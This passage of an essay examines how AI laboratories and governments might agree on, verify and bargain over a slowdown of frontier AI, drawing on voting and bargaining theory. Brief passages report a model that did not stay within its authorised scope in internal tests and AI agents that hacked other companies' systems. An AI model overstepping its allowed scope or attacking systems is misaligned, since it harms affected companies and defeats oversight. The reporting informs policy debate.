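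An auditor or board committee might detect a breach, but the government might never hear of it. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that the accord doesn't require companies to report problems to regulators and sets no reporting deadlines. No federal law specifically requires companies to report AI safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report incidents, but the force isn't a regulator and can't enforce its recommendations.

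The government also has limited means of checking for itself. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main federal agency for testing AI at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, as reported in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed five principles for a federal law:

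- Companies would have to assess the risks of frontier models.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A speed limit would restrict the use of AI to improve AI.
- Companies could not advance beyond set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The risk assessments would be due when a company starts training a model, when it starts using the model internally, and when it releases it. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the testing regime would include the power to block both releases and internal training. Someone would then have the authority to stop a company that breaks the rules, which no one has under the voluntary promises.

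Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days. Suppose a laboratory could otherwise produce four generations of models a year, each with the help of the last. If all work on the next generation stopped for 75 days each time, the rate would fall to about 2.2 a year. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could continue the work during the wait.

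The limit could also ease the commitment problem. A laboratory that has to wait after each advance has less chance to pull far ahead before anyone can respond. Evaluators would have time to examine each model before the laboratory used it to help build a stronger one. But the law would have to exist before one laboratory was strong enough to ignore it, and it would bind only companies within the government's reach.

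Anthropic has adopted a wait of just 14 days for itself, which would allow about 3.5 generations a year in the same example. During the wait, it can still use the new model for safety and security research. That exception makes a breach hard to define as well as detect, because a model that helps engineers find faults in a training system may also help them improve it. Someone checking for a breach would need to see how Anthropic used the model internally and understand what the work was for.

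Anthropic also moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. According to Parekh, Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Employees and evaluators might notice if Anthropic shortened the wait, but no outside body could punish the company for it.

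Mowshowitz doubts that a legal version would be much stronger unless someone specified what happens after a bad result. He thinks companies could easily game the required risk reports, and he sees no guarantee that tests or audits would have consequences. A bill that Anthropic has been promoting would specify what happens next, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. Evaluators would report certain extreme risks within 72 hours, the Commerce Department would take the evidence to a federal judge, and the judge could halt the model's release.

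Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If he would, the obstacle is enforcement, and better verification could remove it. If he wouldn't, he prefers continued development even to a universal pause, and no verification system would change his mind.

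### The United States and China

Amodei's concern about authoritarian states also affects how long American companies could slow down on their own. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the leading US laboratories are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. By that estimate, a six-week delay could use up a quarter of a six-month lead. Amodei wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to preserve the lead, so that American companies could slow down with less risk of losing it.

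The same controls could make an agreement with China harder to reach. Chinese state media treated Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold China back. China Daily, quoted in Tom's Hardware, called it a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. The White House called the dialogue "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue", as ChinaTechNews reported in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

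US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as saying that nobody should have illusions about the countries' differences. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly by the eve of the summit who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

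The clearest result by the start of December concerned weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's statement that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. If either side broke the understanding, the other might not be able to tell whether a person or a machine had made the decision. The other side could respond with sanctions or retaliation, but the governments have announced no agreed penalty.

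Neither government has promised the other to limit the pace of AI development, so there is not yet a pause to verify. The incident channel could still keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack or a secret project. Its usefulness depends on what each government knows about its own companies, and Lee and Hedlin argue that companies give neither government the information the channel would need. They note that the Chinese government has wide powers over its technology companies but divides oversight of AI among several agencies. They expect binding agreements that the two countries can verify to take a long time.

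### Verifying a pause

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, shows what verification might require. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, far fewer than today's leading models need. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common advanced AI chip, would have to keep their chips in declared facilities where inspectors could monitor them.

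These limits rely on advanced chips being easier to count than ideas. Few companies can make the chips, and large data centres need a lot of electricity. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training might use 40% of that capacity. At that rate, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the banned total, which gives inspectors plenty of time to find an undeclared cluster. A hundred such clusters could in theory do it in 18 days, though training a model across many separate sites is much harder. Inspectors would therefore have to look for networks of small clusters as well as large data centres.

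Counting chips also can't show what people do with them. A data centre allowed to run existing models for customers could use them to help design better ones. An inspector would need records of the work, and would have to trust that nobody had altered them. A country could also hide chips it bought before the treaty, or send copies of a trained model abroad in minutes.

Research is even harder to detect. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁵ calculations today would fit under the limit in just over two years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. But a few people with a promising idea need little equipment until they test it at scale. Whistleblowers might expose a large secret programme, but a small team that a government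 has chosen for its loyalty is much less likely to include one.

Embedded evaluators could fill part of this gap within companies, because they can see research plans and internal experiments that satellites and chip registers don't reveal. Between rival states, each government would have to show some of its most valuable secrets to the other's inspectors or to people both trust. The inspectors might learn enough to help their own side catch up. A government might therefore refuse them access even if it were keeping the bargain, so a refusal would be poor evidence of cheating.

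Any estimate of how likely inspectors would be to find a hidden project is largely a guess. An 11% chance of detection per period might be a realistic aim for large training runs. That would be enough to sustain a pause if cheating brought only a modest advantage, but not if a single undetected project could bring a decisive lead.

A treaty would then need a stronger punishment than a return to racing. The MIRI draft would let members take protective action to stop a country from building dangerous AI. A government that thinks a race would kill everyone can make this threat more believably than a threat to race. The threat is much less believable against a treaty-breaker that has nuclear weapons, as both of the proposed leaders do.

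## What happens when parties can misstate their views?

Any rule for finding a fair compromise depends on how much each laboratory or government would dislike a pause. Inspectors can't measure this the way they can count the chips in a data centre. A person unsure which moral theory is right can supply the equivalent information herself by thinking through what each theory implies. She might make a mistake, or settle on the answer that suits her, but the theories have no interests to advance by misleading her.

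A political faction can misstate its views. When Newberry and Ord recast other rules for moral uncertainty as voting systems, they suggest that the designer of an imaginary parliament could rule this out by stipulating that delegates don't vote strategically. Under that stipulation, MEC, for example, becomes a system in which delegates score every option and the option with the highest total wins.

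### When voters gain by lying

Suppose 100 legislators each vote for one option, and the option with the most votes wins. Forty favour fast development, 35 a long halt and 25 a bounded pause. If everyone votes honestly, fast development wins. But the 35 who want a halt prefer a pause to fast development. If they vote for the pause, it wins with 60 votes and they get their second choice instead of their last.

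In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no change to the rule can fully solve this problem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers every voting rule that uses voters' rankings to choose a single winner, without randomness, when at least three options could win. Under any such rule, unless one voter always decides the outcome, some voter will in some situation do better by submitting a false ranking.

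The theorem doesn't imply that lying is common or always harmful. In the example, the false votes lead to a compromise that 60 of the 100 legislators prefer to fast development. But voters have to guess what others will do to know which lie will help them, so the result depends partly on who guesses well.

Some rules avoid the problem but have drawbacks. In a majority vote between two options, nobody gains by voting against her own preference, but whoever picks the two options has a lot of power. Another rule is to draw one ballot at random and adopt the option marked on it. A voter's ballot then matters only if it is drawn, so she should name her true favourite. The delegates in the moral parliament expect a similar lottery, but they negotiate before they vote, and a delegate might get better terms by pretending to dislike a compromise.

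A third possibility is to choose the median voter's favourite option. The theorem covers rules that have to work for every possible ranking, but options for the pace of AI lie roughly on a line from fastest to slowest. If everyone prefers options closer to her own favourite, nobody can gain by lying under the median rule. Here it selects the pause, and a supporter of the halt who claimed to want something faster could only move the result further from the halt. However, real proposals also differ in who must comply and who inspects them, which a single line can't represent. The rule also ignores how much people care. If 51 legislators slightly preferred fast development, they would get it even if the other 49 were terrified of it.

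### Lying about the strength of a preference

The Nash solution does take account of how much people care, so they can lie about that too. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied two parties who use it to divide a single good, such as a sum of money. Both obviously want more, so they can only misstate how much each extra dollar matters to them. A party that cares a lot about the first few dollars and little about the rest gets a smaller share, because extra money adds proportionally little to its gain. Whatever the other party reports, each does best to claim that every dollar matters equally. When both do this, each gets half the money.

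Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, gives an example in which one party gains by lying and the honest party loses. In simplified form, one party values a share of the good at the square root of its size, so a quarter is worth half as much to it as the whole. The other values shares in proportion to their size. If both are honest, the first party gets a third of the good. If it pretends to value shares in proportion too, it gets half, and the honest party's share falls from two thirds to a half.

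Crawford and Varian's result depends on a rule that neither party may claim to like gambling, for example by saying that it would rather toss a coin for everything than take half for certain. Gómez removes this rule and finds that there is no longer one best lie. In the same example, the parties' reports can lead to any split that gives the first party between a quarter and a half. A party that can commit to a claim first has an advantage, because it can choose the split it likes best. If the two claims are too large to be compatible, Gómez assumes that a coin toss decides who gets everything.

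In *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002), the parties can also lie about how they rank the options. Neither party then has a report that is best whatever the other does, and they can end up with an outcome that is worse for both than another they could have reached.

The choice between fast development, a bounded pause and a long halt shows how this could happen. Suppose the speed and delay groups have equal weight, and each truly values failed talks at 0 and the pause at 0.7. If both report their values honestly, the Nash solution is the pause.

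Now suppose the delay group reports that the pause is worth only 0.4 to it. Consider lotteries between the pause and the halt, where p is the chance of the pause. The speed group values such a lottery at 0.7p, and the delay group claims to value it at 0.4p + (1 − p), or 1 − 0.6p. The product is

0.7p × (1 − 0.6p)

This is highest when p is 5/6, so the Nash solution is a five-sixths chance of the pause and a one-sixth chance of the halt. The delay group truly gets 0.75 from this, and the honest speed group gets 0.58. In a real negotiation, the parties would more likely lengthen the pause than draw lots, but the delay group would gain in a similar way.

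If both groups report 0.4, the pause looks worse to each than an even chance of fast development or a halt. The Nash solution is then that coin toss, which is worth 0.5 to each. The table gives the true values, with the speed group's first:

| | Delay group is honest | Delay group lies |
|---|---|---|
| Speed group is honest | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.58, 0.75 |
| Speed group lies | 0.75, 0.58 | 0.50, 0.50 |

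Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A group does better by lying if the other is honest (0.75 rather than 0.70), but worse if the other also lies (0.50 rather than 0.58). Each group therefore wants to convince the other that it will lie no matter what. If neither can, one equilibrium is for each to lie with a probability of 37.5%. Both then lie about 14% of the time, and each group gets an average of 0.66, less than if both were always honest.

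What the delay group gains by lying also depends on the size of the lie. If the speed group is honest, the delay group gains nothing by reporting a value between 0.5 and 0.7, because the Nash solution is still the pause. If it reported 0.31, it would get 0.78 and leave the speed group with 0.51. But if it reported 0.29, the solution would switch to the coin toss, which would give it only 0.5. The lie that gains the most is very close to one that triggers the coin toss, and the delay group can't be sure where the boundary is, because that depends on what the speed group reports.

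Crawford and Varian's limit would prevent the coin toss, since two parties who dislike gambling would never both prefer a toss to splitting the difference. But nobody can impose such a limit on governments or companies.

### Values, forecasts and threats

In this example the delay group lies about its values, which nobody else can observe, but factions can also lie about probabilities. Misstating a probability can do more than misstating a value, because it may change what other people want. On the earlier illustrative figures, someone who counts only people now alive should favour a year's delay if the risk of launching today is above about 8%. A pause advocate who privately puts the risk at 5% might persuade her to support the delay by saying 10%. An accelerationist who privately puts it at 10% might persuade her to support launching by saying 5%. Evidence can eventually expose a false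 forecast, though perhaps only after the decision.

A group can also bluff about what it would get if talks failed. Suppose the speed group claims that failed talks would be worth 0.6 to it, when the true value is 0. If the delay group believes the claim, the Nash solution becomes a one-third chance of fast development and a two-thirds chance of the pause. This is worth 0.8 to the speed group and 0.47 to the delay group. If both groups claim 0.75, no option seems to give both of them as much as they claim they would get without a deal. The talks fail and each gets 0, although both would have gained from the pause.

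A laboratory might exaggerate how quickly it could build superintelligence without anyone else's cooperation. Outsiders can partly test such a claim by examining the laboratory's models, chips and finances. It is harder for them to test a laboratory's claim that it would welcome a slowdown.

### Are the laboratories protecting their market position?

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the leaders of several AI companies called for limits within hours of each other on 30 November 2026. Amodei published his second essay on pacing the frontier. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how intelligent a superintelligence may become relative to humans, under which laboratories would prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global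 pact to keep humans in control of AI.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of the new rules, while companies making many small, customised models could not. VandeHei and Allen point out that AI safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones people can download and alter.

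Smaller companies made a similar complaint about the September proposals. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which has backing from the United Arab Emirates, said that whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market in an industry-wide freeze. He estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the start-up Cohere, objected in the same article that a privately coordinated slowdown would favour the few laboratories with the most computing power, money and customers. The article discloses that Anthropic gives NPR financial support.

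These critics compete with the leading laboratories, so they also have a stake in the argument. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, has less obvious reasons to favour one company over another. He warned that when powerful companies take control of a market, their smaller rivals may have to sell themselves or close.

The critics are right that a freeze could protect the leading companies. But a company can sincerely support a policy that benefits it, just as a doctor can profit from a surgery and still believe the patient needs it. Amodei writes in his second essay that he was working on the risks of AI in 2016, before Anthropic existed, so he can't have taken up the subject to protect its market share. That motive might still influence which policies he supports.

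Economists often judge claims they can't check by asking what the speaker gave up to make them. In 1973 Michael Spence showed that employers could learn about a worker's ability from her degree even if she learned nothing while earning it, provided that less able workers would have had to give up too much to earn one. For a laboratory, the test is whether a company that cared only about its market position would have done the same.

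Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or merely protecting its market. If 90% of sincere companies and 80% of insincere ones would publicly call for regulation, such a call should raise her confidence that the company is sincere from 50% to only 53%. If 60% of sincere companies but only 20% of insincere ones would delay their next model, a delay should raise it to 75%. These percentages are invented to illustrate why a costly act deserves more weight than a public statement.

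A market leader gives up little by calling for rules that apply to everyone, so the call is weak evidence of its sincerity. If every company stops for six months, the leader keeps its place, but it gives up much more by slowing down alone. A leader protecting its position should like a waiting period that applies to all companies, but not one that applies only to companies at the frontier and lets smaller rivals catch up. Support for the second kind would therefore be better evidence of sincerity.

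### What the laboratories have given up

Anthropic's delay to pretraining its next model is unilateral. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial". If the company leads its nearest American rival by three months, a six-week delay could use up nearly half of that lead. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving model capabilities to safety, security and related tasks, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the lost time.

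A sceptical blogger argues in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, because the company is the only source for both the original and new dates. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. The blogger concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay.

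But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the document it filed for its stock market listing in October. It included the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The blogger accepts that the delay is probably real, since a false statement in such a filing can have legal consequences, which also makes the filing better evidence than an essay. However, the stated purpose of the delay was to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, against theft, and a company also has a commercial reason to do that.

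Amodei has also said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. If so, this was a bigger sacrifice than the six-week delay. It also came before September's calls for a slowdown, so Anthropic can't have done it just to make those calls more convincing.

OpenAI has also withheld a model. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the company was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training amid concerns about AI agents that had attacked other companies' systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks.

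These decisions were costly, but they don't show that a company wants the whole industry to slow down. A company interested only in profit might also withhold a model that could hack its customers, much as a carmaker recalls cars with faulty brakes. The decisions do count against the suspicion that the companies invented the danger to win favourable rules, because it would be strange for them to withhold valuable products over a risk they knew to be imaginary.

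### What the lobbying records show

The companies' lobbying may also reveal a gap between what they say and what they want. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia each spent a record amount on federal lobbying between July and September. Their filings list $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

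OpenAI lobbied on safety oversight, cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models and antitrust protection for companies that share information. The antitrust lobbying fits its public position, since companies need protection from antitrust lawsuits to coordinate a slowdown, but they would also need it to divide up the market. Anthropic lobbied on topics including children's online safety, export controls and the electricity costs of data centres.

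Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a lobbying filing names the subject but need not reveal which side the company took. The sums are also too small to tell us much. Anthropic's lobbying cost less than 0.003% of the $81.3 billion it raised in its stock market listing.

Brockman's political donations are harder to reconcile with his public position. He and his wife gave $25 million to a group opposing rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI says they gave it in a personal capacity. The New York Times has since reported that the couple backed out of a pledge of another $25 million, so Brockman may have changed his mind.

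Overall, the evidence supports Anthropic's claim to take the danger seriously better than it supports OpenAI's claim to want binding rules. It remains unclear how much of its lead either company would give up for an industry-wide slowdown. They could show this by backing a law that restricted them more than their smaller rivals.

### China and the risk of catastrophe

Accelerationists often argue that an American slowdown would let China win the race. President Trump wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China", as NPR reports. An American politician or investor loses nothing by saying this, and it supports a policy that many of them want for other reasons. The argument would be more convincing from someone who stood to lose by making it. Nvidia, for example, would lose potential sales if it supported tighter limits on selling chips to China. Anthropic supports such limits, but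 it doesn't sell chips, so it has much less to lose.

Fear of China can also lead to a different policy. Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, wants America to win the race if it can do so safely. But she has called for a negotiated freeze with China on training and releasing new models until both governments can ensure that leading AI systems won't escape human control. We would expect an accelerationist who mainly worried about China to be interested in a freeze that reliably bound both countries, so if he rejected even that, China would not be his real objection.

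Pause advocates can exaggerate too. A frightening estimate can attract attention and donations, and if a forecast of extinction comes true, nobody will be left to check it. Advocates may also have reason to understate their fears. Someone who privately thinks extinction is 90% likely might say "at least 10%", because 10% is enough to justify a pause and sounds more reasonable.

Some people have taken personal risks to give their warnings. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let departing employees like him keep their shares, but he didn't know it would when he refused. The AI company employees who support a ban on superintelligence may also be risking their careers.

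People who expect a catastrophe can bet on it by borrowing money that they must repay only if it doesn't happen. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. That is an annual interest rate of about 5.5% above inflation. A confident pessimist should be glad to borrow on those terms, but so might many people who expect to survive. The sum is also tiny, and a much larger loan would be better evidence of what the borrower believes.

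Someone can pass such a test and still be wrong. Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence that he believed what he said, but it isn't evidence about the probability of a catastrophe. We need research on AI systems themselves to estimate that. The test is most useful in negotiations, where the parties need to know what the others will accept.

### Can a procedure make honesty pay?

One remedy is to make people give up something scarce when they claim to care about an issue. The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes, in which each member of a committee has a fixed number of votes to use over a series of decisions. Suppose five legislators each have two votes in total to use on two AI motions. The two who favour delay care most about mandatory safety tests, so they put all four of their votes on that motion. If the three who favour speed split their six votes evenly between the motions,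 they lose on the tests by 4 to 3. They could put more votes on the tests, but then they might lose the other motion.

Pretending to care about everything is pointless under this system, because a vote used on one motion isn't available for the next. Casella, Andrew Gelman and Thomas Palfrey tested the system in laboratory experiments published in 2006. The participants didn't follow the theoretically ideal strategy, but they cast more votes on decisions that mattered more to them. The total benefit to the group was close to what the theory predicted. In a later study by Casella, Palfrey and Raymond Riezman, minorities won some decisions with little or no loss to the group as a whole.

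Storable votes need a series of decisions that people care about to different degrees. They could help a legislature decide on safety tests, data centres and export controls. They wouldn't help much with a single vote on whether to halt AI development, because everyone would cast all their votes on it.

Jobst Heitzig and Forest Simmons designed a method for single decisions. In its basic form, which they published in 2012, each voter names a consensus option and a fallback option. If everyone names the same consensus option, it wins. Otherwise, the fallback option on a randomly drawn ballot wins.

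In the three-option example with two equal groups, the random draw is worth 0.5 to each group and the pause is worth 0.7. If everyone else names the pause as the consensus, a voter who refuses gives up 0.7 for 0.5. She can't improve her terms by claiming that the pause is worth only 0.4 to her, the lie that worked under the Nash solution, because voters don't report values on the ballot. But a group could still threaten to withhold its consensus while the parties discuss which option to name.

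This basic method has two weaknesses. One stubborn voter can force the random draw on everybody. If the speed group had 80% of the votes, the draw would be worth 0.8 to it, so it would reject the pause. Heitzig and Simmons developed variants to deal with partial agreement, some of them with Sara Constantino. In computer simulations, majorities couldn't consistently shut out minorities, and overall welfare was similar to that under existing methods. The simulations can't show whether legislators would accept even a small chance of the outcome they fear most.

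A mediator might also help by hearing each side in private and proposing terms without revealing what either said. Research on AI mediators has so far focused on helping people find common ground. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published trials of one such system, the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements for the group, predicts how each member would rank them, and uses a voting rule to pick one. The members criticise that statement, and the system revises it.

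Across the trials, which involved more than 5,000 people in the UK, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Groups were also less divided after the discussion. These results are encouraging, but the participants were not negotiating over a binding policy, so they had little reason to lie. If the winning statement became law, a group could gain by pretending to be outraged by every draft that fell short of its demands. The system's voting rule has no special protection against this, since the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to it too.

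Even with a perfect mediator, some worthwhile deals would fail because one side held out for more. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each privately know what a good is worth to them. They proved that if it isn't clear in advance that both would gain from a sale, no voluntary procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does, unless an outsider subsidises it. The factions would also have to trust the mediator with their secrets, which would be difficult if one of the laboratories had built it.

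## How does coalition power change the outcome?

A faction can be honest about its values, trust its opponents and still get nothing, because the others have enough votes without it. In the Nash model, a moral theory's influence changes smoothly with the person's credence in it. If her credence in the speed theory rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the Nash solution for the three options is still the bounded pause. In a legislature that decides by simple majority, the outcome can change from a long halt to fast development if the speed group goes from 49 to 51 seats.

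### Votes and power

In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure how much power a bloc gets from its votes. If blocs join a coalition one at a time, the pivotal bloc is the one that brings the coalition up to the number of votes it needs. A bloc's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible joining orders in which it is pivotal.

Suppose a legislature has blocs of 49, 48 and 3 votes, and 51 votes win. Any two blocs form a majority, so whichever bloc joins a coalition second is pivotal. Each bloc joins second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a power index of one third, even though the largest has about 16 times as many votes as the smallest.

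| Blocs | Needed to win | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 49, 48 and 3 | 51 votes | 1/3 each |
| 51 and 49 | 51 votes | 1 and 0 |
| A veto holder and two possible partners | The veto holder and either partner | 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 |
| Any three | All three | 1/3 each |

A veto holder is a party whose refusal is enough to block a decision. In the table's third example, the veto holder is pivotal in the four orders in which it joins second or third. In the other two orders, it joins first and the next partner to join is pivotal. Shapley and Shubik calculated that the US President has about a sixth of the power to pass federal laws, with the House and Senate sharing the rest equally.

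The index treats every joining order as equally likely, which is unrealistic when blocs have firm views. If the bloc of 49 wants fast development and the bloc of 48 wants a long halt, they are unlikely to form a coalition. The bloc of 3 then decides which side wins. If its members care only about money for their home states, they can sell their votes to the higher bidder, and 3% of the legislature determines the pace of AI. By contrast, a theory with a credence of 0.03 would normally have very little influence on the Nash solution.

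### The advantage of making the proposal

Parties with equal voting power can end up with very unequal shares. In 1989 David Baron and John Ferejohn modelled three parties that divide something worth 1 by majority vote. One party, picked at random, proposes a division, and the parties vote on it. If they reject it, a proposer is again picked at random, but the delay multiplies the value of any later deal by δ, a number between 0 and 1.

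A party that rejects a proposal expects a one-third share in the next round, which is worth δ/3 to it now. The proposer needs only one more vote, so it offers one partner δ/3, keeps 1 − δ/3 and leaves the third party nothing. If δ is 0.9, the shares are 0.7 for the proposer, 0.3 for the partner and 0 for the third party. Before anyone knows who will propose, each party's expected share is one third, the same as its index.

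Guillaume Fréchette, John Kagel and Steven Lehrer tested a five-person version of the model in experiments published in 2003. Proposers took more than the others, but less than the model predicts.

The Nash solution would give three equally weighted parties one third each. It also never leaves a party below its disagreement point, but a majority can. Suppose again that failed talks are worth 0.8 to the speed group and 0.1 to the delay group. A speed group with 51 votes can pass fast development, which is worth 1 to the speed group and 0 to the delay group, leaving the delay group below its disagreement point. With equal weights, the Nash solution is a lottery with about a 60% chance of fast development and a 40% chance of the bounded pause, worth 0.88 to the speed group and 0.28 to the delay group.

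### When joining forces weakens a party

Factions can merge or split to gain power, but merging sometimes backfires. John Harsanyi described one such case in 1977, using Nash's original rule with equal weights. If the United States, Britain and China must all agree on how to share something worth 1, each gets one third. If the United States and Britain negotiate as a single party, they get one half between them, less than the two thirds they would have had separately. By merging, they give up one of their two vetoes. Harsanyi called this the joint-bargaining paradox.

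The paradox disappears if a merged party keeps its members' combined weight. The United States and Britain would then have a weight of two thirds and still get two thirds. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model works this way, so splitting a theory does not change the outcome.

Real allies do better to stay separate if every party has one veto, but they may do better to merge if a majority decides. For example, when the blocs of 48 and 3 merge, their combined power index rises from two thirds to 1.

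### Trading votes across issues

Legislators often vote for something they dislike in return for support on something they care about more. They are bargaining over a package, which is also how Jenny avoided the small-world problem. But a package can benefit the legislators who trade votes and harm everyone else.

Suppose three blocs of equal size vote on whether to require safety audits of AI companies and whether to override state AI laws. The numbers show how much each bloc would gain or lose:

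| | Audits | Override | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bloc | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Industry bloc | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| States' rights bloc | −1 | −6 | −7 |

If the blocs vote on each motion separately, both motions fail by two to one. If the safety and industry blocs trade votes, both motions pass, and the states' rights bloc loses 7. The Nash solution would rule out this outcome, because the states' rights bloc ends up worse off than with no deal.

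The traders may suffer too if others copy them. If each pair of blocs makes one such trade, on different motions, every bloc gains 3 from each of its own two trades and loses 7 from the trade between the other two, so all three end up worse off than if nobody had traded. William Riker and Steven Brams called this the paradox of vote trading in 1973.

### The attempt to stop states regulating AI

Since 2025 the US government has repeatedly tried to override state AI laws, which lawyers call preemption. The people with the power to propose, decide or block have changed along the way:

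| Step | Proposer | Pivotal votes | Veto holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on state AI laws, mid-2025 | House Republicans, then Senator Ted Cruz | Four Republican senators | A majority in either chamber; the President |
| Executive action, from December 2025 | The President | None | The courts |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Seven Democratic senators | Republican leaders in Congress; any 41 senators; the President |
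| Senate talks, September 2026 | Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar | Seven Democratic senators | The same |
| New majorities and a rewritten FRONTIER Act, from November 2026 | Trahan | Four Republican senators | Democratic leaders in Congress; any 41 senators; the President |

In May 2025 the House passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, but a budget bill needs only a simple majority. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* explains that the Senate version offered $500 million in new broadband money to states that complied. A state that took any of this money and then regulated AI could forfeit its share of another $42.5 billion.

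The ban was part of the Republicans' main budget bill, so a Republican senator who disliked the ban could stop it only by voting against the whole bill, unless the Senate voted on the ban separately. An amendment made that possible. If all 47 Democrats voted to remove the ban, they needed only four Republicans. If those four acted together, the Senate had blocs of 49, 47 and 4, any two of which had a majority.

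Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn had written to her party's leader asking to drop the ban, and Obsolete reports that two colleagues had apparently signed her letter. The bill's authors then cut the ban from ten years to five, probably to win her over, and tried to exempt state laws on subjects such as children's online safety. The proposer in Baron and Ferejohn's model also concedes just enough to get the missing votes.

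In their model, though, the partner knows exactly what the offer is worth. Here, laws were exempt only if they did not impose an "undue or disproportionate burden", and the Institute for Law & AI thought the exemptions would probably fail to protect them. Blackburn abandoned the compromise, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

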